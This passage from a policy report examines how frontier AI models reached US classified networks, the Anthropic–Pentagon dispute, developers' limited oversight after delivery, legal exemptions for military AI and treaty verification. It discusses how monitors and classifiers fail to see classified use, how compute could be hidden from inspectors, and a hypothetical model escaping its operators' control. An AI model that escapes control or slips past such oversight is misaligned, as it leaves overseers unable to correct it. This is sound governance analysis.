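The Pentagon has meanwhile concluded that it doesn't fully understand how to bring commercial services onto its secret networks. On 27 October Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, ordered the department's Science, Technology and Innovation Board to study the use of commercial AI and cloud services on those networks. MeriTalk reported that the board will examine what buildings, computing and network equipment the services need, how suppliers could get access to customers' data on classified networks,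 and whether the purchasing rules suit such services. Under Michael's memo, the study must start by 26 November and can take up to twelve months, so the findings may arrive after DISA has awarded the Core contract.

The board will also consider a common security authorisation, under which one approval would cover several military departments and defence intelligence organisations. Separate approvals now give agencies a reason to keep separate systems. If one approved system could serve them all, the Pentagon might concentrate its AI chips in fewer, larger clusters. That would have the same mixed effect on inspection as the contractors' move into Amazon's secret region.

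## How frontier models reached classified networks

JWCC supplies the machines, but the AI models that run on them reached the Pentagon through separate agreements with their developers. Until early 2026, Anthropic was well ahead of its rivals in classified work.

### One supplier, then four contracts

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. The military got Claude through partner companies, which built it into their own products. One partner was Palantir, whose Maven Smart System analyses military data and helps plan operations. According to DefenseScoop's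 *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, none of the other companies first chosen for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, had a model in classified use at the time.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat. In September 2026 The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The government had blacked out much of the text.

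Under these contracts, all four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, what they expect future models to do and what could go wrong. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on military missions and threats, partly to inform how the companies develop and release their technology.

Classified briefings are a further problem for an exemption defined by purpose. A developer may change its next general model because of one, and it would train that model on commercial chips. A limit on the size of training runs would still cover that training run, but it would be unclear whether a rule about "military AI" did.

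### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause for every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

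Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for each limit in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, the company thought Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to.

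Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* reported that Pentagon officials said the disputed uses were already forbidden, because humans stay involved in lethal decisions and the military does not conduct domestic surveillance. They objected to a private company setting the limits. They also worried that a model might refuse during an operation and that people could die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The disagreement was therefore more about who could decide how the military might use Claude in the future than about its current uses.

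At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that the company was a supply chain risk.

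### The replacements

xAI had agreed to terms with the Pentagon for classified systems earlier in February, and OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February, the day of the deadline. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published the next day, OpenAI (2026) said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It also said that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

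On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use" (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Michael described the group as a mix of companies with proprietary models, suppliers of open-source models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. Of the four hyperscalers that hold JWCC contracts, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle are included largely as hosts, while Google also trains one of the leading models.

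Some of the companies in the announcement had contracts and others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or give any dollar amounts. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful" standard. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

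Removing Claude took longer than planned. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, or by 2 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. The users had no obvious reason to share the Pentagon's interest in the switch going well, but Michael was the one reporting their views.

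The removal also gives rare evidence of how fast a military can withdraw a model from classified systems. The military needed more than six months, even though it had an order from the president, a legal power over contractors and several competing replacements. An agreement that required a state to withdraw a dangerous model from its classified networks would probably have to allow a similar period, during which outsiders would have to rely on the state's own reports of progress.

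Breaking Defense noted reports in May that, despite the ban, the Pentagon's National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model, which was not publicly available at the time. A public ban on a supplier is therefore weak evidence that secret systems don't use its models.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The California case concerned a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which requires the risk to come from an "adversary". On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it, denied it a hearing before acting, and had no reasonable basis for thinking that it would sabotage its own model. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation. Her permanent injunction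 remains in place, and there had been no further action in the case when National Law Review published *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Challenges to it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against Anthropic two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that the company had good intentions but held that the law doesn't require bad intent, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not cover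 a supplier that openly enforced limits the government disliked.

The two rulings can coexist because the laws define risk differently. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, while the rest of the government may use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

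### What a developer can see after delivery

The lawsuits produced the best public evidence on how much a developer can see and control once its model is on a classified network. In March the government argued that Anthropic's continuing access to military systems was a danger. Anthropic answered in an April filing that after deployment it had no visibility, no technical means of intervening and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test each model before using it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government later abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down its control, but the government dropped the claim even though it had the systems, the staff and a strong motive to prove it.

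According to the California court, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which gives each request a risk score but can't block anything or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic's two limits were promises in a contract, which it had no technical way to enforce. It also couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did.

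So Anthropic learned about military uses much as outsiders did, or by asking. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Separately, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic filed in court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael cited the executive's questions as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working, while the company suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

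A developer still controls what it delivers. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic might have no back door but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The judges wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An agency could refuse an update and keep the old model, but it would fall behind. The developer's influence is therefore strongest when a new version crosses the air gap, and after that it depends on what the customer allows.

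### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI says it has kept more control than this. It lists three uses it won't allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also describes four protections.

The Pentagon gets the models only through a cloud service, so it can't install them on "edge" devices such as a drone's computer. OpenAI runs its own safety systems around the models, including classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers by type and can flag forbidden ones. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The contract also sets limits, and OpenAI could terminate it if the Pentagon broke them. According to OpenAI, this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

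Whether it can do so depends on details OpenAI hasn't published. On a classified network, someone with a clearance, and probably admission to the relevant compartment, has to read what the classifiers flag, and couldn't report the contents to uncleared managers. Updating the classifiers requires the government's permission to bring new software across the air gap. Classifiers also work on text, which may not reveal a request's purpose. For example, a request to find patterns in a million phone location records looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans.

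The cloud-only rule is easier to check, because it depends only on whether a model is installed on a device. But it is a weaker barrier to fully autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests, because a model in a data centre could still direct a weapon for as long as the radio link held. OpenAI argues that such weapons would need a model on the device, which is right for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its link.

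The contract language that OpenAI published also leaves the Pentagon considerable room. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Warren notes that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining what is appropriate. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. The published text cites the directive by its 2023 date, but its general reference to law and policy has no date.

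On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The limit on intelligence agencies may be the easiest to check, because it restricts who may use the service and not only how.

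The released contract papers support part of OpenAI's account. An amendment dated 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside military organisations, including the combatant commands that run operations. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it, so outsiders can't tell whether it lets OpenAI see how the Pentagon uses its systems, lets the Pentagon see into those systems, or both.

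### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Another released document, a version of the contract labelled P00003, is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's description. It calls for OpenAI to test and refine "mission models", defined as models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines a request, usually because its developer trained it to. In February OpenAI had said it was not giving the Pentagon models with the guardrails off.

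OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the clause was in the final contract. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*) that the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

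The Intercept had reasons to doubt this. It had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final one. The government promised to provide the correct version but gave no date. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about mission models, but all the text beneath it is redacted.

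The papers show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused. They don't show whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one, and the denials could well be true, since agencies sometimes release the wrong drafts. Either way, an outsider who has tested a model's public version can't assume that the classified version behaves the same. Claude is an example that doesn't rely on disputed documents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

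### Google, xAI and open-weight models

Much less is public about the other suppliers. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this is weak evidence that they have no oversight, because the papers cover the 2025 prototype contracts. The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on the two companies' classified deployments. The trade publication Built In reported that Google, xAI and OpenAI had agreed to lift their guardrails for government users on unclassified systems, which suggests that Google and xAI were less inclined than Anthropic to insist on limits.

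Developers may have no oversight of open-weight models at all. Once a developer hands over the weights, whoever has them can run the model, train it further or remove its refusals without telling anyone. Michael called open-source AI a new effort for the Pentagon. He presumably meant models from Nvidia and Reflection, though the announcement doesn't specify which of the eight companies will provide open models.

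| Supplier | Publicly known limits on classified use | Publicly known oversight after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its removal | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | None by the company; risk scores stay with the government |
| OpenAI | Three red lines, within "all lawful purposes" | Company-run safety systems and cleared staff, according to OpenAI |
| Google and xAI | "Lawful operational use" | No oversight section in the 2025 papers; classified contracts not released |
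| Nvidia and Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | No terms released; open weights would need no developer involvement |

The Pentagon wants several interchangeable suppliers, which also weakens each supplier's bargaining position. If a developer insists on seeing more than the Pentagon likes, the Pentagon can move the work to a competitor or to an open model, as it did with Anthropic's.

### What developers could tell an outside verifier

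A developer could easily tell a verifier which versions of its models it had delivered for classified use, and when. If a model was trained on commercial chips, inspectors could already know how much computing the training took. The delivery record would then show that the classified network had received a finished model, which would explain how a capable model got there without a secret training run.

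If OpenAI's safety systems log every request, they could also help account for computing. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per parameter (a model weight) for each token (a short piece of text the model reads or writes). If a model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and a classified cluster processes a trillion tokens a day, the cluster performs 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The hypothetical company's 20,000 exempt chips can do about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day at the rate used earlier, so the logs would account for 58 percent of their work. The other 42 percent could reach the limit of 10^26 FLOP in about 343 days.

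The estimate would be rough, because chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training one, so the same requests might take up more of the cluster's time. A developer's logs also cover only its own models, so on a network with eight suppliers, an inspector would have to add up several sets of logs and compare the total with the cloud company's record of machine use. Any use missing from the logs might be an open-weight model answering questions, a translation program or a training run.

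Company oversight also has a different target from most proposed agreements. OpenAI's red lines concern how people use a finished model, and its classifiers would not detect training on other machines. The red lines are closer to the promise reportedly made in Shenzhen that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. A classifier that detected an attempt to give a model control of weapons would produce evidence relevant to that promise. But China would have little reason to trust a report from a company that the Pentagon pays, and the company would need the Pentagon's permission to send one.

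The engineers posted to military commands might be the most informative witnesses, because they know both the model and how people use it. Two of the six layers in the RAND design, staff interviews and whistleblowers, depend on people like them. Under their clearances, they would not be allowed to talk to a foreign inspector unless the government authorised it, and the government would choose what the interview covered.

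The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal obstacle. Under the majority's reading, a supplier can be a security risk if its product might deny the military a function, whatever the supplier's motive. A chip maker that installed a lock to enforce limits on training might fit that description. The law also covers data extraction, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, so a device that only reported on a chip's work might fit too. The defense secretary doesn't have to exclude such suppliers, and presumably wouldn't do so over equipment that a treaty required. But if a company built these features before any treaty existed, the Pentagon could exclude it from defense work.

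## The view that classified computing should stay outside monitoring

Some people would exempt classified computing from monitoring under any AI agreement. Inspectors would monitor commercial chips, but the parties would not have to tell each other anything about their classified ones, including how many they have. The Pentagon already has a similar arrangement with suppliers, deciding what they may install on its classified networks and what they may tell outsiders. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have adopted versions of the exemption in their own AI rules.

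### The argument from sovereignty

Under the Treaty on European Union, national security is the "sole responsibility of each Member State". A government answers to its own citizens if it fails to defend them, but a foreign inspectorate would face no consequences for weakening their defences. EU countries kept control of national security even though they share a court, a parliament and much of their law. The United States and China, whose armed forces plan for war with each other, have far less reason to give it up. Since 1947, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade has similarly let governments withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their "essential security interests".

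Supporters of an exemption also worry about what monitoring would reveal. A live record of a cluster's activity could show when an operation is under way, and a rival could infer something about capability even from a simple chip count. With a model of the size assumed earlier, the hypothetical company's 20,000 exempt chips could process at most 1.7 trillion tokens a day, or about 35 billion messages of 50 tokens each. A rival that knew the number of chips could compare that limit with its own military traffic and judge whether an American agency could read all of it or only part. If the count doubled within a year, the rival might suspect a new programme.

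The rival could make only a crude estimate, because it would have to guess the size of the model and what else the cluster is used for. It would also learn much less from a yearly total than from an hourly log. The worry about intelligence is therefore a strong argument against live monitoring but a weaker one against an occasional declaration.

The last argument is that governments may not accept a treaty that covers classified computing. Kratsios's warning about global governance and Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" were responses to talks that didn't cover it. A treaty that opened secret data centres would require far more of governments, and China's is unlikely to be more willing. If the choice is between an agreement with an exemption and no agreement, the exemption may be a small concession. Even the planned government "AI factories" are small beside Amazon's wider expansion.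 Frontier developers also train their strongest models on commercial chips and deliver the finished models to the government, so inspectors who saw only the commercial side would still see most of the training that matters today, as long as it stays there.

### Exemptions in European law

The EU's AI Act has the best-known exemption. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries.

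ECNL (2022), a European group that works on non-profit law, objected that an early draft did not make clear whether it covered a system that a company developed on its own initiative to sell for military use. The final wording largely settles this in the company's favour, because it depends on the purpose of the sale rather than on who started the work.

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two reasons for the military exclusion: the treaty article on national responsibilities, and public international law, which governs defence policy and which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework". A system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act, and a military system comes under it if the police or a civilian agency starts to use it.

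*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary, argues that the Act's exemption for national security contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. Governments evidently wanted the exemption enough to risk a conflict with the EU's court.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, treats national security and defence separately in its 2024 AI convention. Governments don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but the European Commission (2025) notes that these activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention sets no such condition for defence matters, which "do not fall within the scope of the Convention", in line with the Council's founding statute.

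Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security provision a blanket exemption and says it applies regardless of what type of entity does the work. "Blanket" is a little strong, because the exemption has a condition. But each government would judge for itself whether its secret activities met that condition, so the difference in practice may be small.

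### Exemptions in American law

American states instead regulate developers and leave gaps where the federal government is involved. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property. The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exclusion while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

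The law has two more gaps. A developer may redact its published documents to protect "the national security of the United States", although it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the full version for five years. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a Pentagon contracting officer can override part of a state law by writing a secrecy clause into a contract.

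The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same federal exclusion and the same right to redact. It doesn't have the contract clause, but federal law would still override the act in a direct conflict. The act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another "nongovernmental organization", so a government agency that trained a model itself would not count as a developer.

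Illinois, unlike California, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and show it the unredacted documents. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. This is a small domestic version of managed access, and it shows that a legislature can protect a secret while still letting an outsider check it. The law would not by itself let an auditor see information that federal secrecy rules protect.

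New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in March 2026, it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As in California, developers may redact text for national security if they justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment brought the two laws closer together.

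There is now almost no federal monitoring for classified computing to be exempt from. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and capacity, which is close to what a treaty would need. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, he created a voluntary review of frontier models before release in June 2026.

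The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the one-page text has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. Google is the only one of the four hyperscalers that signed. Neither these accounts nor the fuller one in Business Standard's *US AI accord* mentions an exception for defence, but companies have little need of one when they can ignore the promises without penalty.

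### How much the precedents prove

All the binding laws here exempt defence or national security, largely because the lawmakers had limited authority over them. California can't regulate the Pentagon, the EU has no general power over its members' national security, and the Council of Europe's statute excludes defence from its work. The exemptions are therefore weak evidence that two sovereign states would reject an agreement without one. States have often accepted limits on defence in treaties that restrict their own weapons.

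The EU recital gives critics of the exemption some support, because it leaves military AI to public international law, and a treaty between the United States and China would be part of that law.

Supporters can reply that these limits on authority exist because states refused to give the power away. That is a fair point about permanent institutions with courts and majority votes, but it is a weaker objection to a treaty that a government negotiates clause by clause and can leave.

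### One model, commercial and then secret

To see the gaps, suppose a large American developer trains a general-purpose model on commercial chips with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it in the United States and Europe. It then sends a copy to an American top-secret cloud region, where its cleared engineers fine-tune the copy on intelligence reports with another 10^24 FLOP. One intelligence agency uses the fine-tuned copy, which never leaves the region. Assume all the laws below are in force, including those that start in 2027 and 2028.

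| Rule | Original model | Tuned copy | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models | Outside, because it is used only in the United States | Whether a copy in a European secret region would escape the duties on models |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments that join must regulate its use | Governments may leave it out | Who would check the human rights condition |
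| California | Framework, public report, incident reports | Federal exclusion, redactions, contract clause | Whether a new report is due, and which incidents count |
| Illinois | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Federal exclusion and redactions | What an auditor without a clearance could see |
| New York | Published safety protocols | Redactions | How much of a report would stay visible |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and outside audit | No reported exception | How the company would monitor a model it can't observe |

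Most of the duties apply to the original model, whatever happens to the copy. The copy is harder to classify, but it is still a frontier model in California because the law adds the developer's later tuning to the original training. The total is 3.01 × 10^26 operations, and it would have exceeded the threshold even with only an hour of tuning.

But a company only has to publish a new report when it "deploys" a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, which presumably includes an intelligence agency. Deployments mainly for developing or evaluating the model are exempt, and a company could try to claim this exemption because the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with the four developers were for prototypes. The company also decides what counts as a substantial modification, since the law requires each large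 developer to explain in its own framework how it makes that judgement.

Whether a report is due also depends on who tunes the model. If the company hands over an unmodified copy and the agency's staff then tune it, the company has delivered nothing new. The law counts changes that "the developer applies", and in Illinois the agency isn't a developer. A report could therefore be due for only one of two identical models in the same region, if the company tuned that one and the agency tuned the other.

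The laws are least clear about accidents. Suppose the tuned copy escapes its operators' control during a lawful operation and somebody dies. The federal exclusion is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", but both state laws list "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as a reportable incident without mentioning catastrophic risk, so the exclusion doesn't obviously apply. On a plain reading, the developer would have to notify California within 15 days and Illinois within 72 hours.

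In practice it probably wouldn't, because its duty begins only when it learns of the incident, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer may have no view of a classified system after delivery. If its cleared engineers did find out, a secrecy clause in the developer's own contract with the federal government would suspend the California duty, but one in the contract of an intermediary such as Palantir would not. In that case the developer would have to rely on federal secrecy law, which would very likely override the state's law, though the California act doesn't settle the matter.

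If the secret region were in an EU country and served that country's intelligence agency, Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act would exempt the AI system the agency used. But the exemption refers to "AI systems", and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately, with the heaviest duties on those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider would therefore keep its duties for the original model. One could argue that the tuned version is also a model to which the exemption doesn't apply, though a national government would surely dispute that.

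As it stands, the case is fairly reassuring for someone monitoring an agreement, because the commercial chips did 99.7 percent of the computing and inspectors could have seen all of it. But if the company uses 10^26 FLOP inside the region to train the copy further with reinforcement learning, inspectors could not see a quarter of the computing, and the finished model might have abilities that testers of the public version never saw. The legal status of the copy would be almost the same in both cases, because most of these rules depend on who uses a model and for what.

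### Purpose is hard to pin down

Critics of an exemption also focus on purpose. Most of these laws depend on what an AI system is for, but the same chips and models serve several purposes, often on the same day. *The AI Act National Security Exception* makes the related argument that national security, which is exempt, is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which is not. For example, an agency that uses one model to track a foreign spy and a drug smuggler is doing both kinds of work.

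The American regions have mixed cases too, such as contractors' own projects in Secret-East and the Genesis Mission's science on the nuclear weapons cloud.

The EU's word "exclusively" is meant to keep such mixed systems under the law, but a foreign inspector, unlike a European court, could not check a claim of exclusive use. California's legislature seems aware of the general problem. Its law directs state officials who review the definitions of frontier models and developers to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The law sets no similar aim for its exclusion of federal activity.

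Supporters answer that governments routinely draw such lines. Export-control officials decide which chips are sensitive, partly by their performance, and then ask who the buyer is and how it will use them. US procurement law has long had a separate category for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. The category generally excludes routine payroll and personnel software. Officials apply these categories to thousands of purchases, and the categories remain useful despite hard cases.

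The comparison is good evidence that a workable line can be written down, but weaker evidence that a rival could rely on it. Export controls depend on licences, records and sometimes visits to the buyer, and smugglers still get chips through. The exemption supporters want would rule out the visits. In procurement, the government that draws the line also benefits from it, and no foreign state's security depends on whether the Pentagon has put a payroll system in the right category.

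A treaty could exempt any computing that a government has approved for secret work, which would avoid the question of what the computing is for. Approval is documented, and everything in Secret-East would be exempt, whether it was used to plan a missile defence or to run a contractor's research. But this would let each government set the size of its own exemption. The Pentagon could enlarge its exemption by approving another data hall, and if it didn't have to announce the approval, the other parties would not know.

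## The view that exempt computing should sit apart and be declared

On this view, states could keep foreign inspectors out of their classified computing, but they would have to put it at separate sites and declare where each site is and how many AI chips it holds. A government that had to declare every exempt site could no longer enlarge its exemption in secret. Inspectors could fully monitor every other AI chip, whatever its owner said it was for.

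In the earlier example, a declaration of 20,000 exempt chips accounted for the gap between the 120,000 chips sold and the 100,000 that inspectors found. Suppose the company then moves 20,000 commercial chips to a hidden warehouse. Inspectors now find 80,000, and the government can explain the loss only by raising its declaration to 40,000, which its rival would see. This check works without anyone entering the classified site, because the number of exempt chips can't exceed the number made minus the number inspectors have counted.

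Declaring exempt chips lets other states estimate how much misuse is possible, though it doesn't prevent misuse. A rival that knows there are 20,000 exempt chips can work out that a forbidden training run would take about 145 days, and then decide whether to accept that risk, ask for a lower ceiling or refuse to sign.

The method depends on good factory records. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. A government could therefore have an undeclared reserve of older chips. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and the reserve's share of the world's computing would shrink as newer chips replaced older ones.

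### Two proposals against colocation

Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of dozens of ways to check an AI agreement includes keeping AI chips away from other kinds of computing and keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities. They recommend both to aid inspection, not as conditions for a military exemption, but an exemption based on separate sites would need much the same boundaries.

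The main reason to separate AI chips from other computing is to make outside measurements easier to interpret. In what the catalogue calls power accounting, inspectors compare the electricity the declared chips should use with what the site actually uses. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. If a site with that many monitored chips also had 10,000 hidden ones, it would use about 13 megawatts, or 10 percent, more than expected. But if 20,000 classified chips shared the same electricity supply, their use could vary by up to 26 megawatts for reasons the government wouldn't explain, and inspectors could easily miss the hidden chips.

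Separation would also make an agreement easier to enforce. In an emergency, a state could prove it had stopped training by cutting the power to a data centre, but it would be reluctant to do this if the same building ran hospital records or a payment system.

Inspectors who came to a military site to count AI chips might see other secrets, so the host would have a good reason to restrict their visits. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments not to put AI data centres on such sites. Under an agreement with an exemption, this advice would apply to the monitored chips. A developer that moved its commercial training onto a military base would make that training much harder to inspect, even if nobody claimed it was exempt.

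The catalogue rates both proposals "High" for feasibility, meaning that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle, and estimates that each would take one to two years to design and implement. The ratings assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The ratings are good evidence that separation wouldn't require inventing new technology, but they don't show that the Pentagon or its Chinese counterpart would agree to it.

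### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear law already has an exemption of this kind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bans nuclear weapons for all its members except five recognised nuclear powers. The other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards. But the treaty doesn't forbid non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors, and a navy won't let inspectors monitor its submarines.

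The negotiators dealt with this in paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017), the negotiators included the paragraph specifically to accommodate naval propulsion. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, traces the exemption to Italy and Germany, which pressed for it during the talks.

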